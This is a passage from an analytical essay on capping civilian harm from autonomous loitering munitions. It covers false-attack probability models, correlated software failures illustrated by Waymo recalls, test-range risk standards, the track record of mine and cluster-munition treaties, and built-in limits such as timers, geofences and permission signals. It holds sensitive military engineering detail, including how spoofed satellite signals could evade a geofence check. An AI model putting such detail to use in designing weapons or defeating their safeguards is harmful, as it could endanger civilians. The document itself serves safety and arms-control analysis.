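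Air Force researchers have used a similar calculation for decades. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplied the number of confusable objects per square kilometre by the chance of an error at each one. The result, α, is the rate of false attacks per square kilometre. The chance of searching an area *A* without a false attack is then

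e^(−α*A*)

The invented square has 12.5 civilian vehicles per km², so α is 0.125 and α*A* is 0.5. The formula gives a 39% chance of a false attack, almost the same as before.

Jacques cared about false attacks mainly because they waste munitions. In his example, a munition searched 50 km² for a single target, and its chance of success began to drop quickly once α rose above 0.01 per km². At that point α*A* is 0.5, the same as for the invented munition, so the invented munition is at about the level where false attacks start to be a serious military problem as well as a humanitarian one. Jacques also stressed that α depends on the place. He expected it to be much lower for a munition looking for Scud missile launchers in a desert than for one looking for a command van near a highway intersection.

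The risk falls if there is a real target to find, because a munition that has attacked a personnel carrier cannot go on to attack a bus. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derived formulas for a munition that sweeps an area once and is equally likely to find its one target anywhere in it. If *q* is the chance of recognising the target and *a* is the expected number of false matches in a full sweep, then

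P(attacks the target) = *q*(1 − e^(−*a*))/*a*

P(attacks something else) = 1 − P(attacks the target) − (1 − *q*)e^(−*a*)

The invented classifier recognises 90% of military vehicles, so *q* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.5. With one carrier in the square, the munition has a 71% chance of attacking it, a 23% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle and a 6% chance of attacking nothing. If the carrier has driven away, which the unit may not know, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is 40%.

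These percentages depend on the number of civilian vehicles. If the munition strays over a town with 200 vehicles per km² and searches there for 30 minutes, it will pass about 2,000 vehicles. At least one false match is then practically certain, and even a classifier with one-tenth the false-match rate would produce one almost nine times out of ten.

### A cap on the number of attacks

An engagement cap is the largest number of attacks a weapon can make after one activation. A munition that destroys itself when it strikes has a cap of one, and a drone with four small missiles has a cap of four. If a unit launches 100 of the hypothetical munitions, they can make at most 100 false engagements, even if the classifier is useless and every munition is over a town.

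Calculating the expected number of false engagements requires an error rate, unlike calculating the worst-case bound of 100. If each munition searches its own square with 50 civilian vehicles and no real targets, the expected number is 100 × 40%, or about 40.

The expected number and the worst case are both useful but easy to misuse. A manufacturer might quote the expected number as a limit, when the real number could be much higher, and a campaigner might quote the worst case as a forecast. The worst case is much easier to defend in a dispute, because the two sides only have to agree on how many munitions the unit launched and how many warheads each one carried.

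### Why copies of the same software fail together

If the 100 munitions made their errors independently, there would nearly always be between 30 and 50 false engagements. The chance that all 100 attacked civilian vehicles would be 0.4¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰, which a planner might reasonably ignore.

But the munitions carry the same software. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, a light snowfall makes the classifier mistake every civilian vehicle for a military one. On that day all 100 munitions will attack civilian vehicles, so the chance of the worst case is at least 1%. The average rises only from about 40 false engagements to about 41, so a planner who looked only at the average would hardly notice the problem.

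In a milder example from Jacques, 60% of the non-targets are of a type that fools the munition 5% of the time, 10% are of a type that fools it 10% of the time, and 30% are of a type that fools it 20% of the time. A munition that meets a non-target of unknown type has a 10% chance of attacking it. If one munition has already made that mistake, the object is probably of a more confusing type, so the chance that a second munition also attacks it rises to 14.5%. Jacques assumed that the munitions err independently once the object's type is known. Two copies of a neural network looking at the same bus from the same angle would probably agree far more often than this assumption implies.

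Robotaxis provide real examples. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to the same wrong prediction about how the pickup would move. Nobody was hurt. The company began sending out a fix nine days later and finished updating the whole fleet on 12 January.

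Larger groups of Waymo cars made the same mistake in 2026. On 19 April, cars in the Phoenix area drove into freeway construction zones five times, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones (The Washington Times, 2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), filed with the US road safety regulator for a recall of up to 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zones, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took corrective action, but in November three of its cars entered the same closure on Route 101 (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

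These cases show that copies can fail together, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many other Waymo cars passed the same cones and handled them correctly.

Correlated errors also weaken the safeguard of having a second munition confirm each target before either one attacks. If the two munitions' errors were independent, the false match rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of a false engagement among 50 vehicles would fall from 40% to 0.5%. If the second munition always agreed with the first, the chance would stay at 40%. The true figure is somewhere in between, and the manufacturer may not know where. Jacques recommends sending munitions along offset paths and from different directions, so that their sensors get different views of an object. Giving the second munition a different type of sensor would probably help more.

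Some physical limits can also fail together. If all 100 munitions use the same satellite signals to stay inside their squares, one transmitter sending false signals could lead many of them out. Batteries are less vulnerable, although one bad production batch could affect many munitions. UNIDIR warns that complex systems have many such shared connections, and that serious accidents have happened despite several layers of backup equipment.

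### From strikes to casualties

Calculating a limit on casualties from a limit on attacks also requires the size of each explosion and the number of people nearby. Boulanin and colleagues recommend constraints on a weapon's effects, among other controls. The simplest such constraint is a smaller warhead.

Washburn's *Notes on Firing Theory* describes a standard way to measure a warhead's effect. Each explosion kills any target within a lethal radius *R*, which varies from one explosion to the next. The lethal area is π times the average of *R*². Using the square of the average radius instead gives too small an answer. If the radius is 5 metres half the time and 15 metres the other half, the average radius of 10 metres gives an area of 314 m², but the correct lethal area is 393 m².

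For simplicity, suppose the invented warhead always kills everyone within 10 metres, so its lethal area is 314 m². Suppose civilian vehicles carry two people on average, and 500 people per km² are outdoors. A strike on a civilian vehicle would then kill an average of two occupants and 0.16 bystanders. With a 40% chance of a false engagement, the expected harm is about 0.85 deaths per munition, or 85 for a launch of 100.

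Strikes on correctly identified targets can also kill civilians. If there is one personnel carrier in the square, the expected number of civilian deaths per munition is about 0.5 from false engagements and 0.1 from strikes on the carrier that kill people standing nearby. A better classifier would not prevent the deaths near the carrier.

The worst case depends on the most crowded place the munition could hit. If that is a full bus at a stop, with 60 people within 10 metres, 100 munitions could kill up to 6,000 people. This figure still doesn't depend on the classifier, but it assumes a crowd size, and a market could be much more crowded. The calculation should also use the greatest distance at which the warhead can kill, because an average lethal area doesn't account for fragments that fly unusually far.

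### Which inputs an outside party can measure

The worst-case harm depends mostly on the weapon's physical properties, while the expected harm also depends on the classifier and on who is in the area.

| Input | Needed for | What an outside party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed, flight time and glide | Reach | Fly sample munitions until they come down |
| Wind | Reach | Use weather records to choose a maximum |
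| Containment area | Vehicles and people at risk | Read the declared coordinates and test the boundary |
| Attacks per munition | Worst case and expected harm | Count the warheads |
| Number of munitions launched | Worst case and expected harm | Ask for a declaration, which may be hard to confirm |
| Lethal area and greatest lethal distance | Worst case and expected harm | Set off sample warheads among instruments |
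| People in and around vehicles | Worst case and expected harm | Estimate from surveys and images |
| Civilian vehicles the munition will pass | Expected harm | Count them in recent images, which soon go out of date |
| False match rate | Expected harm | Run trials, which apply only to similar conditions |
| How often copies fail together | Chance of many errors at once | Run several copies on the same scenes |

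The expected harm calculation multiplies the false match rate by the number of vehicles, the two inputs that are hardest to measure. If each estimate could be too low by a factor of three, the expected number of false matches could be too low by a factor of nine. An outside party can still check the arithmetic and ask for the result under more pessimistic assumptions.

### How test ranges limit risk

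Peacetime test ranges already calculate limits of this kind for missiles and other weapons that might go off course. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) advises US ranges to try first for complete containment, which means keeping the hazards of both normal and failed flights inside a controlled area. They calculate the risk to people only if they cannot contain the hazard. According to the standard, containment usually costs less to assess and needs less data than calculating risk.

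If a range has to accept some risk, the standard sets numerical limits on it. A casualty here is a person who is seriously injured or killed. Individual risk is the chance that one particular person becomes a casualty, and collective risk is the expected number of casualties among everyone exposed.

| People exposed | Individual risk per mission | Collective risk per mission | Collective risk per year |
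|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| People essential to the mission | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

A range could therefore run 30 missions a year at the full limit for the public. If it calculates deaths separately, the collective limit for the public is 0.00003 deaths per mission. Ranges also set up danger zones, keeping uninvolved aircraft out of airspace where the chance of a hit by dangerous debris exceeds 1 in a million and warning ships away from areas where it exceeds 1 in 100,000.

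Unmanned aircraft have their own guidance, the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018). A test flight passes if the range can contain it over an area without people, and the range must verify this by monitoring the area or fencing it off. If necessary, the aircraft must carry an independent, highly reliable safety system, such as a flight termination system, which ends the flight in a controlled way. A flight that the range cannot contain may still pass if expected casualties are below one per million flight hours. Testers must also look for failures that could disable several parts at once.

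Flight termination creates a danger wherever the aircraft comes down. The 2023 standard calls for ranges to check that their rules for ending a flight do not create an unacceptable risk. For a loitering munition that destroys itself when it crosses a boundary, this means checking who lives just outside the boundary.

According to the standard, the 90% confidence interval for the risk of a rocket launch can span several orders of magnitude. A calculated risk of 0.00005 casualties might really be 0.000005 or 0.0005. Launch sites can ignore this uncertainty only if the calculated risk is below a third of the limit. Otherwise, they must estimate the uncertainty before they approve the launch.

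The invented munition would fail because its expected 0.85 deaths are about 8,500 times the limit of 0.0001 casualties. To meet that limit among 50 civilian vehicles, its false match rate would have to be below about 1 in a million. By the rule of three, testers would need more than three million independent trials without a false match to show this. Alternatively, the unit could keep the 1% classifier and use the munition only where the expected number of civilian vehicles was about one in every 200 missions.

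Staff at a peacetime range can postpone a test, but an army that waits may lose the battle. The law of war also permits some civilian harm that no range would allow. The limits for ranges are therefore not a fair standard for combat, but the method would carry over fairly well. A commander could contain the weapon where possible, calculate the remaining risk, state how uncertain the figure is, and record who accepted the risk.

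### Choosing a limit

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the calculation doesn't determine that. The Range Commanders Council reasons that the public should face no more risk than it already does from comparable activities that people don't choose, such as other regulated industries. It allows people essential to a mission to face as much risk as workers in other dangerous jobs.

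Regulators also revise their figures. Under older US rules for commercial space launches, the FAA allowed 0.00003 expected casualties from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and distant blast. The rules in force in 2025 have a single limit of 0.0001 for the public, according to the FAA. The totals are nearly the same, but one hazard can now account for all of the allowed risk. A range commander can exceed even a published limit for reasons of national need. Under the standard, this should be documented in a waiver, preferably before the mission, so an inspector can find out who allowed the extra risk and why.

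A planner can start from an acceptable risk and work backwards to a limit on the weapon's area. Suppose the commander will accept a 5% chance of a false engagement if the carriers have left. With a 1% error rate per vehicle, the munition may pass only five civilian vehicles. At 12.5 vehicles per km², that allows an area of about 0.4 km², a square 640 metres across. A carrier driving at 10 m/s could cross it in about a minute, so the unit would have to know almost exactly where the carrier was before launching.

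A stricter match threshold can reduce the risk with less loss in the chance of hitting the target than a smaller square. In the road example, a stricter threshold cut the false match rate to 0.1%, but the classifier then recognised only 60% of military vehicles. With one carrier in the original 4 km² square, the formulas from Kish and colleagues give a 3% chance of a false engagement instead of 23%, and a 59% chance of hitting the carrier instead of 71%. Many commanders would probably accept that exchange, although, unlike the smaller square, it relies on a measured error rate.

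Kish and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their example, in which a munition meets about 25 false targets on average. With no limit on false attacks, the best threshold gave the munition a 53.5% chance of attacking the real target and a 31.8% chance of attacking a false one. When they limited the chance of a false attack to 20%, the chance of attacking the real target fell only to 48.3%. They wrote that the designer or mission planner sets this limit, but did not suggest a value. A later Air Force thesis, *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007), also maximised successful attacks under a limit on false ones.

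The researchers also considered a threshold that can change during the flight. With no limit on false attacks, the best strategy is to become less and less selective, because an unused munition is worth nothing once the flight ends. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. A limit on false attacks makes the threshold more nearly constant, and changing the threshold improved the munition's chance of success by at most 3.4% in their example. A rule that fixes the threshold before launch would therefore reduce the chance of success very little, and it would prevent the dangerous drop in selectivity.

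The best way to limit correlated errors is to limit the size of each launch. Instead of launching 100 munitions at once, the unit could launch ten, look at what they hit, and then decide whether to launch more. A software fault would then cause at most ten false engagements before anyone could notice it. This fits Brehm's argument that attacks need limits in space and time so that people can recognise changed circumstances and adjust. The pause works only if someone can see the results and has the authority to stop further launches. In Phoenix, the second car hit the pickup even though several minutes had passed since the first collision.

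Launching in batches has military drawbacks. After the first ten strikes, the other personnel carriers may scatter or hide. A unit facing a large armoured attack may not have time to wait between batches, while one hunting a few parked vehicles probably does.

### When the limit has to be zero

An engagement cap is a whole number, so the lowest cap that allows an attack is one. If a full bus might be in the containment area, and the commander decides that the attack must carry no risk of killing the people on it, then a cap of one is too high. Shortening the flight or improving the classifier makes a strike on the bus less likely but doesn't rule it out. The commander can instead choose an area without civilians, use a weapon that somebody steers to a confirmed target, or not attack.

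The law of war does not usually demand this. Under its proportionality rule, an attack with a very small chance of hitting a bus may be lawful if the target is important enough. But to rely on that chance being small, the commander needs evidence that it is. Without a credible error rate for the place and the weather, it would be safer to assume the munition will strike the worst thing within reach. On that assumption, an attack on one personnel carrier would rarely be proportionate near a busy road.

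Civilian regulators and companies sometimes set the limit at zero. The 2018 range guidance says that if testers can't contain a hazardous flight or calculate its risk, and have no compelling need for the data, they must avoid the test. After the November construction-zone incidents, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. The company had not finished a fix for the closed-lane problem, so its interim remedy was to remove the cars' ability to use freeways.

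## Building the limits into the weapon

Waymo could recall its cars to enforce the freeway limit, but an army may have no contact with a munition when a limit has to take effect, so the limit must be built in before launch. Governments have written such requirements since 1907, first for sea mines, then for landmines and cluster munitions. These weapons have crude sensors or none, and their record is the best available evidence of how well built-in limits work in war.

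### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. If it drifts, that ship may be a neutral merchant vessel weeks later and far away. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, deals with this danger through the design of the weapon. Its first article forbids states:

- to lay unanchored contact mines, unless these become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
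- to lay anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose;
- to use torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target.

A mine can meet these rules without recognising anything. For an anchored mine, a designer could use a switch that stays in the armed position only while the mooring pulls on it. The one-hour limit starts when the user's control ends, so the convention in effect specified what a weapon should do after losing contact with its user.

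The convention set no failure rate. States that did not yet own suitable mines only had to convert their old ones "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* reports that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. The article concludes that the convention still influenced customary law, but the convention is poor evidence of whether the mechanisms worked.

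### Landmines that expire

The CCW's members adopted rules on landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, distinguishes two ways for a mine to expire. Self-destruction means that an automatic mechanism destroys the mine. Self-deactivation means that the mine stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out, so the mine becomes safe without a self-destruct mechanism having to work.

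The protocol's technical annex sets two limits on anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to hand-laid mines outside marked areas. Within an area that soldiers have marked, fenced and kept under watch, an army may lay mines that last for years, provided it clears them before leaving.

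If an army scattered 10,000 mines that just met the standard, 1,000 would remain after 30 days and ten would still work after 120. The standard therefore allows the back-up to fail in only 1% of the mines that did not self-destruct. In an electronic mine, a battery that dies early is a common but fairly benign fault, because it prevents self-destruction but also stops the sensor. A fault that blocked self-destruction but left the battery working would be worse, though the battery would still run down eventually.

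All anti-personnel mines must also give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as the signal from 8 grams of iron in a single lump. This gives clearance teams a better chance of finding mines that failed to expire.

The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties, which accepted some large exceptions. A state could postpone the expiry rules for existing mines for up to nine years, and Belarus invoked that clause in 2004, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need expiry mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol specifies no failure rates for them. It also requires annual reports but provides for no inspections.

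### Thousands of duds in Kuwait

American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how they worked. Each mine tested its own circuits as it armed, and about 0.5% failed this test and blew themselves up immediately. A timer was set to destroy the rest after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Designers made the timer err early, so a four-hour mine could go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes but was not supposed to last beyond four hours. As a back-up, the batteries would run out within 90 to 120 days, which is at least 540 times as long as the four-hour setting.

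The Pentagon claimed that 99.99% of the mines self-destruct, which would have left about 12 duds. A clearance company, Conventional Munitions Systems, reported finding 1,977 duds in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors.

Pentagon officials disputed the company's data, with some reason. The company reported 746 duds of one anti-tank type, although the Pentagon had records of firing only 432. Without that type, 1,231 duds remain, still about 100 times the expected total. If all the mines of other types had landed in that one sector, their failure rate would have been about 1%, and if some had landed elsewhere, it would have been higher. The Pentagon gave GAO no alternative count, and its own project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and thought the record-keeping was thorough and accurate.

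The Pentagon's figure was based on many tests. Over 14 years, testers at a proving ground set out almost 67,000 self-destructing mines and found no live ones afterwards. By the rule of three, that suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000. Field conditions probably made the difference, since army manuals warn that these mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces. One manual put the share that fail to self-destruct at 2% to 5%.

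The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The testers counted live mines, while the company counted everything that had not exploded, and some of its duds may have had flat batteries. A mine with a flat battery no longer functions as a mine, so it would count as a success under the 1-in-1,000 rule, but it still contains explosives. Former employees of the company told GAO that they thought they had seen duds explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

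Amended Protocol II came later, but its 30-day standard would have allowed 10 per cent of the 118,000 mines, or 11,800, to be duds, far more than the company found. Many American officers had little faith in the technology either. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that officers had privately said they would never use scattered mines where their own troops had to operate, even if the mines were supposed to self-destruct.

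### Bomblets in Lebanon

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases many small bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode can lie on the ground for years, so manufacturers added self-destruct mechanisms. The best-known bomblet with such a mechanism was the M85, which Israel used in Lebanon in 2006. Its makers and the states that stockpiled it claimed that fewer than 1% failed.

King, Dullum and Østern studied strike sites in southern Lebanon for *M85* (2007) and estimated that about 10% of the M85 bomblets, which have a self-destruct mechanism, had failed. At the three sites with good enough data for firm conclusions, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. These figures leave out cases in which a whole container failed to open properly. The M85 failed less often than older American bomblets without self-destruct mechanisms, but the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement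 came from the mechanism and how much from better manufacturing or newer stock.

Damage to the duds helps explain why they failed. An M85 spins as it leaves the shell, and the spin helps arm it by moving a slide into position. In many duds, a blow during ejection, excessive spin or a collision with another bomblet had interfered with arming before the slide moved. The impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism both depended on this arming step, so neither could work.

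Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal this weakness because testers usually fired the bomblets onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works well and the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. King and colleagues concluded that no one could accurately assess whether a munition met a maximum failure rate, and warned against basing a treaty on such a limit.

### Nine submunitions instead of hundreds

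The negotiators of the 2008 cluster munitions treaty had this study in front of them and did not exempt bomblets just for having a self-destruct mechanism, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines. Under the treaty, published as the ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a weapon with explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if it meets all five of these conditions:

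- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Bomblets like the M85 weigh only about 300 grams, far too little to pass the weight test. The exemption does not specify a failure rate. Four of its conditions concern physical features that an engineer can count, weigh or find inside the weapon, but the condition about a single target object depends on the submunition's sensors.

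The cap on the number of submunitions probably does the most to protect civilians. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) gives the example of an American missile that carries 950 bomblets. If 10% fail, each missile leaves 95 duds. A weapon with nine submunitions and the same failure rate would leave about one, and could never leave more than nine. The organisation also calculates that even a 1% failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

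Electronic mechanisms can fail too. Human Rights Watch (2016) found evidence of failures in at least three attacks in Yemen with the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American cluster munition whose submunitions have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Some submunitions were still attached to the canisters that should have released them, which shows that a self-destruct mechanism may be of little use if the weapon fails at an earlier step. Nobody has published how many submunitions worked, so the failure rate in those attacks is unknown.

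Lithuania has since left the cluster munitions treaty, arguing that the technology has advanced and that better self-destruct mechanisms reduce the humanitarian concerns. Norwegian People's Aid rejects this and says that no new cluster munition, on the market or in development, meaningfully changes the study's conclusions.

### Why states banned anti-personnel mines

A timer limits how long a mine can kill, but it has no effect on who can set the mine off. A pressure plate responds to a farmer's foot just as it does to a soldier's, so the false match rate is close to 100% among civilians who step on a working mine. Amended Protocol II could shorten the danger to 30 days for most scattered mines, but that limit did not protect civilians who crossed the field before the mines expired.

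The protocol also releases an army from its duty to guard and clear fenced minefields if enemy action forces it out of the area. A moving front line could therefore leave long-lived mines behind, unguarded.

In December 1997, a year and a half after negotiators finished Amended Protocol II, 122 countries met in Ottawa and signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The ICRC says most states had decided that restrictions were not enough for mines that people set off, though they left anti-vehicle mines legal.

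The Ottawa treaty allows armies to use mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) treats human control as the difference between these mines and the banned ones, because the soldier can look at who is there before detonating the mine. It also argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce. An inspector who finds a banned mine in a depot has found a violation and doesn't have to estimate whether more than 1 in 1,000 would still work after 120 days.

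The ban seems to have worked reasonably well for two decades. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since its adoption, although major military powers such as the United States, Russia and China never joined.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five European countries have left the Ottawa treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026, and Poland on 20 February. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a French news agency report. All five governments cited the threat from Russia.

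UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports the case for leaving made by Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, deputy head of the Polish parliament's defence committee. She said that Ukraine used almost three million anti-personnel mines on its border at the start of the invasion and significantly delayed the Russians. She argued that in a war there would be mines on Polish soil anyway, and that the only question was whether some of them would be Polish.

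The military benefit is hard to verify. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon could not give GAO any evidence that its 118,000 mines had caused enemy losses or slowed enemy movements. But American forces were mostly attacking in that war, and mines are likely to be more useful to a country defending a long border.

Ukraine has not left the treaty but says it has suspended it for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. The monitoring group behind the annual Landmine Monitor reports that Ukraine has used and produced new mines, including 3D-printed ones that drones drop, and that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively.

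Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. Withdrawals from the treaty can't explain the total, since none took effect before the end of the year. Despite the withdrawals, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty in 2025 and Lebanon joined in 2026, according to Boursorama. It now has about 162 members.

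A country that leaves the Ottawa treaty but remains a party to Amended Protocol II must still follow the protocol's older rules on expiry. The protocol treats mines dropped from an aircraft as remotely delivered, and this presumably includes drones. Poland is looking for suppliers of systems that lay mines by drone. Any anti-personnel mines these systems scatter would then need to self-destruct within 30 days, with a self-deactivation feature as a back-up.

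### Five limits for a loitering munition

For autonomous weapons that a user cannot monitor and switch off, the ICRC wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. Self-neutralisation makes a weapon inoperable without destroying it. The wording closely follows the rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines in Amended Protocol II and, like that rule, specifies neither a time limit nor a failure rate.

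The table covers the simplest versions of several ways to build limits into a loitering munition like the one in the earlier examples. Its entries are based on engineering reasoning about an invented weapon, not on test results.

| Limit | Needs the classifier? | If satellite positioning is lost | If the radio link is lost | State after a typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | No | Keeps counting | Keeps counting | Armed, if the clock stops |
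| Finite battery | No | Keeps draining | Keeps draining | Inert, but perhaps later than planned |
| Position limit | No | Cannot tell where the boundary is | Still applies the stored boundary | Armed and possibly outside the area |
| Attack counter | No, if it counts shots | Keeps counting | Keeps counting | Able to attack again, if the count resets |
| Remote deactivation | No, but a person has to notice the problem | Still works, though the operator may not know where the munition is | Stop command cannot arrive | Armed |

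All of these except the battery typically fail dangerously, because something has to work to stop the weapon. Designers can reverse this by making the warhead depend on a continuous signal. For example, a switch in the firing circuit might stay closed only while a timer supplies current to it. If the timer expires, breaks or loses power, the switch springs open and the warhead cannot fire. A switch that jams or welds shut would still defeat this, so a careful designer would put two different switches in series.

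### Timers and batteries

A timer is accurate and easy to set. For a 20-minute limit, a designer could copy the American mines and put all the error on the early side, so that the munition disarms between 16 and 20 minutes after launch.

A battery is a cruder limit, and it may do little to limit how long the munition can wait. Suppose the munition uses 300 watts in flight, while its sensors and firing circuit need only 5 watts. A battery that lasts for 30 minutes of flight holds 150 watt-hours. If the munition landed on a roof and switched off its motor, the same battery could keep the sensors and warhead ready for 30 hours, making the munition something like a landmine.

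One solution is to give the firing circuit its own small battery and a resistor that drains it from launch, regardless of what happens in the rest of the munition. Once that battery is flat, the warhead cannot fire electrically, even if the timer has failed. The timer and the drained battery share few parts, unlike the two mechanisms in the M85.

### Position limits

A position limit, or geofence, compares the munition's location with a stored boundary and blocks attacks outside it. Armed forces already have access to this technology. According to Borghoff and colleagues, the avionics of the HX-2, a strike drone made by the German company Helsing, support geofencing.

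Without satellite positioning, a munition can estimate its location from its accelerometers, but the error grows quickly. A constant accelerometer error *b* produces a position error of *bt*²/2 after time *t*. If *b* is 0.01 m/s², the estimate is wrong by 18 metres after one minute, 450 metres after five minutes and about 16 km after half an hour.

A designer can use this to set a time limit. A munition that keeps 200 metres inside the boundary should disarm 200 seconds after losing the signal, when the accumulated error reaches 200 metres. The calculation ignores other sources of error, such as a wrong initial speed or heading, so a real limit would have to be shorter.

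The munition can also start a dive inside the boundary and hit something outside it. A 45-degree dive from a height of 500 metres carries it 500 metres forward, so it needs a second margin of that width. With both margins, the munition could start a dive only within a central square 600 metres on a side, which is 9% of the area of the 2 km square in the earlier example. Software that predicted where each dive would end could recover much of the lost space, but the limit would then depend on that prediction.

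False satellite signals are more dangerous than missing ones because they give the munition no obvious trigger to disarm. It can compare the satellite position with the one calculated from its accelerometers and disarm if they disagree. This should expose a sudden jump of several kilometres, but an enemy who shifts the signal slowly might keep the disagreement within the accelerometers' expected error.

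### Attack counters

Counting attacks is trivial when a munition has one warhead and destroys itself. It is harder for a drone with four missiles whose commander has authorised two attacks. If the drone's software keeps the count in ordinary memory, a brief loss of power could reset it to zero and allow more attacks. Permanent memory would help, as would small fuse wires, one of which burns out with each launch, but loading only two missiles is simpler.

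A counter can also depend on perception without its designers intending it. Suppose a gun may engage three targets and can fire several bursts at each. The software must decide whether each new burst is aimed at the same target or a new one. If it loses track of a vehicle and finds it again, or confuses two vehicles, the count will be wrong. The Uber car in Tempe had this kind of problem when it discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified her. A cap on bursts or rounds avoids the problem, though it may stop firing before the gun has finished with a legitimate target.

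### Remote deactivation

Remote deactivation lets an operator who sees over a video link that a munition is heading for a bus order it to stop. None of the other limits allow this, so remote deactivation is worth having even though an enemy can jam it. But if the munition dives for only ten seconds, the operator has very little time to act.

Designers can make a lost link safe by replacing the stop command with a permission signal. The munition stays armed only while it receives the signal, and disarms after a set period without it. Each signal needs a different cryptographic signature, or an enemy could record one signal and replay it to keep the munition armed.

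This is close to the 1907 rule, but the one-hour limit that negotiators chose for drifting mines would be far too long for an aircraft. At 30 m/s, the munition could fly 108 km in that time.

The military objection is serious, because armies want autonomous munitions partly for their ability to keep working under jamming, and a munition that disarms when it loses contact gives the enemy an easy defence. A commander who expects heavy jamming will want a long grace period or none of these rules at all. If the army removes the permission signal, the timer, the battery and the number of warheads are the only limits left, so it would make sense to set them more tightly.

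### Which state is safe

A falling aircraft can still injure people. If the hypothetical munition weighs 10 kg and comes down at 30 m/s, it has 4,500 joules of kinetic energy, about 300 times the 15-joule injury limit in the US rules for drones over people. Its unexploded warhead also lands with it. Destroying the munition in the air removes most of the explosive but scatters fragments over a wider area.

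Over a town, it may be better to disarm the munition and steer it to an empty field, if it can still determine its position. Over open country, self-destruction leaves less explosive behind for a child to find. The designer has to choose in advance or let the user choose before launch. Either way, the munition should probably not rearm if the lost signal returns, since an enemy could be sending it. This rule wastes some munitions when the signal is lost only briefly.

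Disarming is a poor default for a gun that protects a ship, because an incoming missile may then kill the crew. It would be safer for the gun to fail by ending automatic firing and handing control to a person. That works only if the crew have the training and time to take over.

### Software limits and physical limits

A technician can change a timer setting from 12 minutes to 30 in a few seconds, and one software update can change it in every munition in an army's stockpile. If battery capacity set the limit instead, the army would have to buy larger batteries, open every munition to install them, and check that the munitions still fly properly with the extra weight. Physical limits are therefore much more likely to stay in place when a commander is impatient or an enemy hacks the software.

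Software is better for limits that have to suit a particular attack. A boundary around one village has to be changed for the next mission, and engineers can't redesign the battery for each one. They can also correct a software mistake quickly, whereas a batch of defective self-destruct mechanisms may stay in storage for decades.

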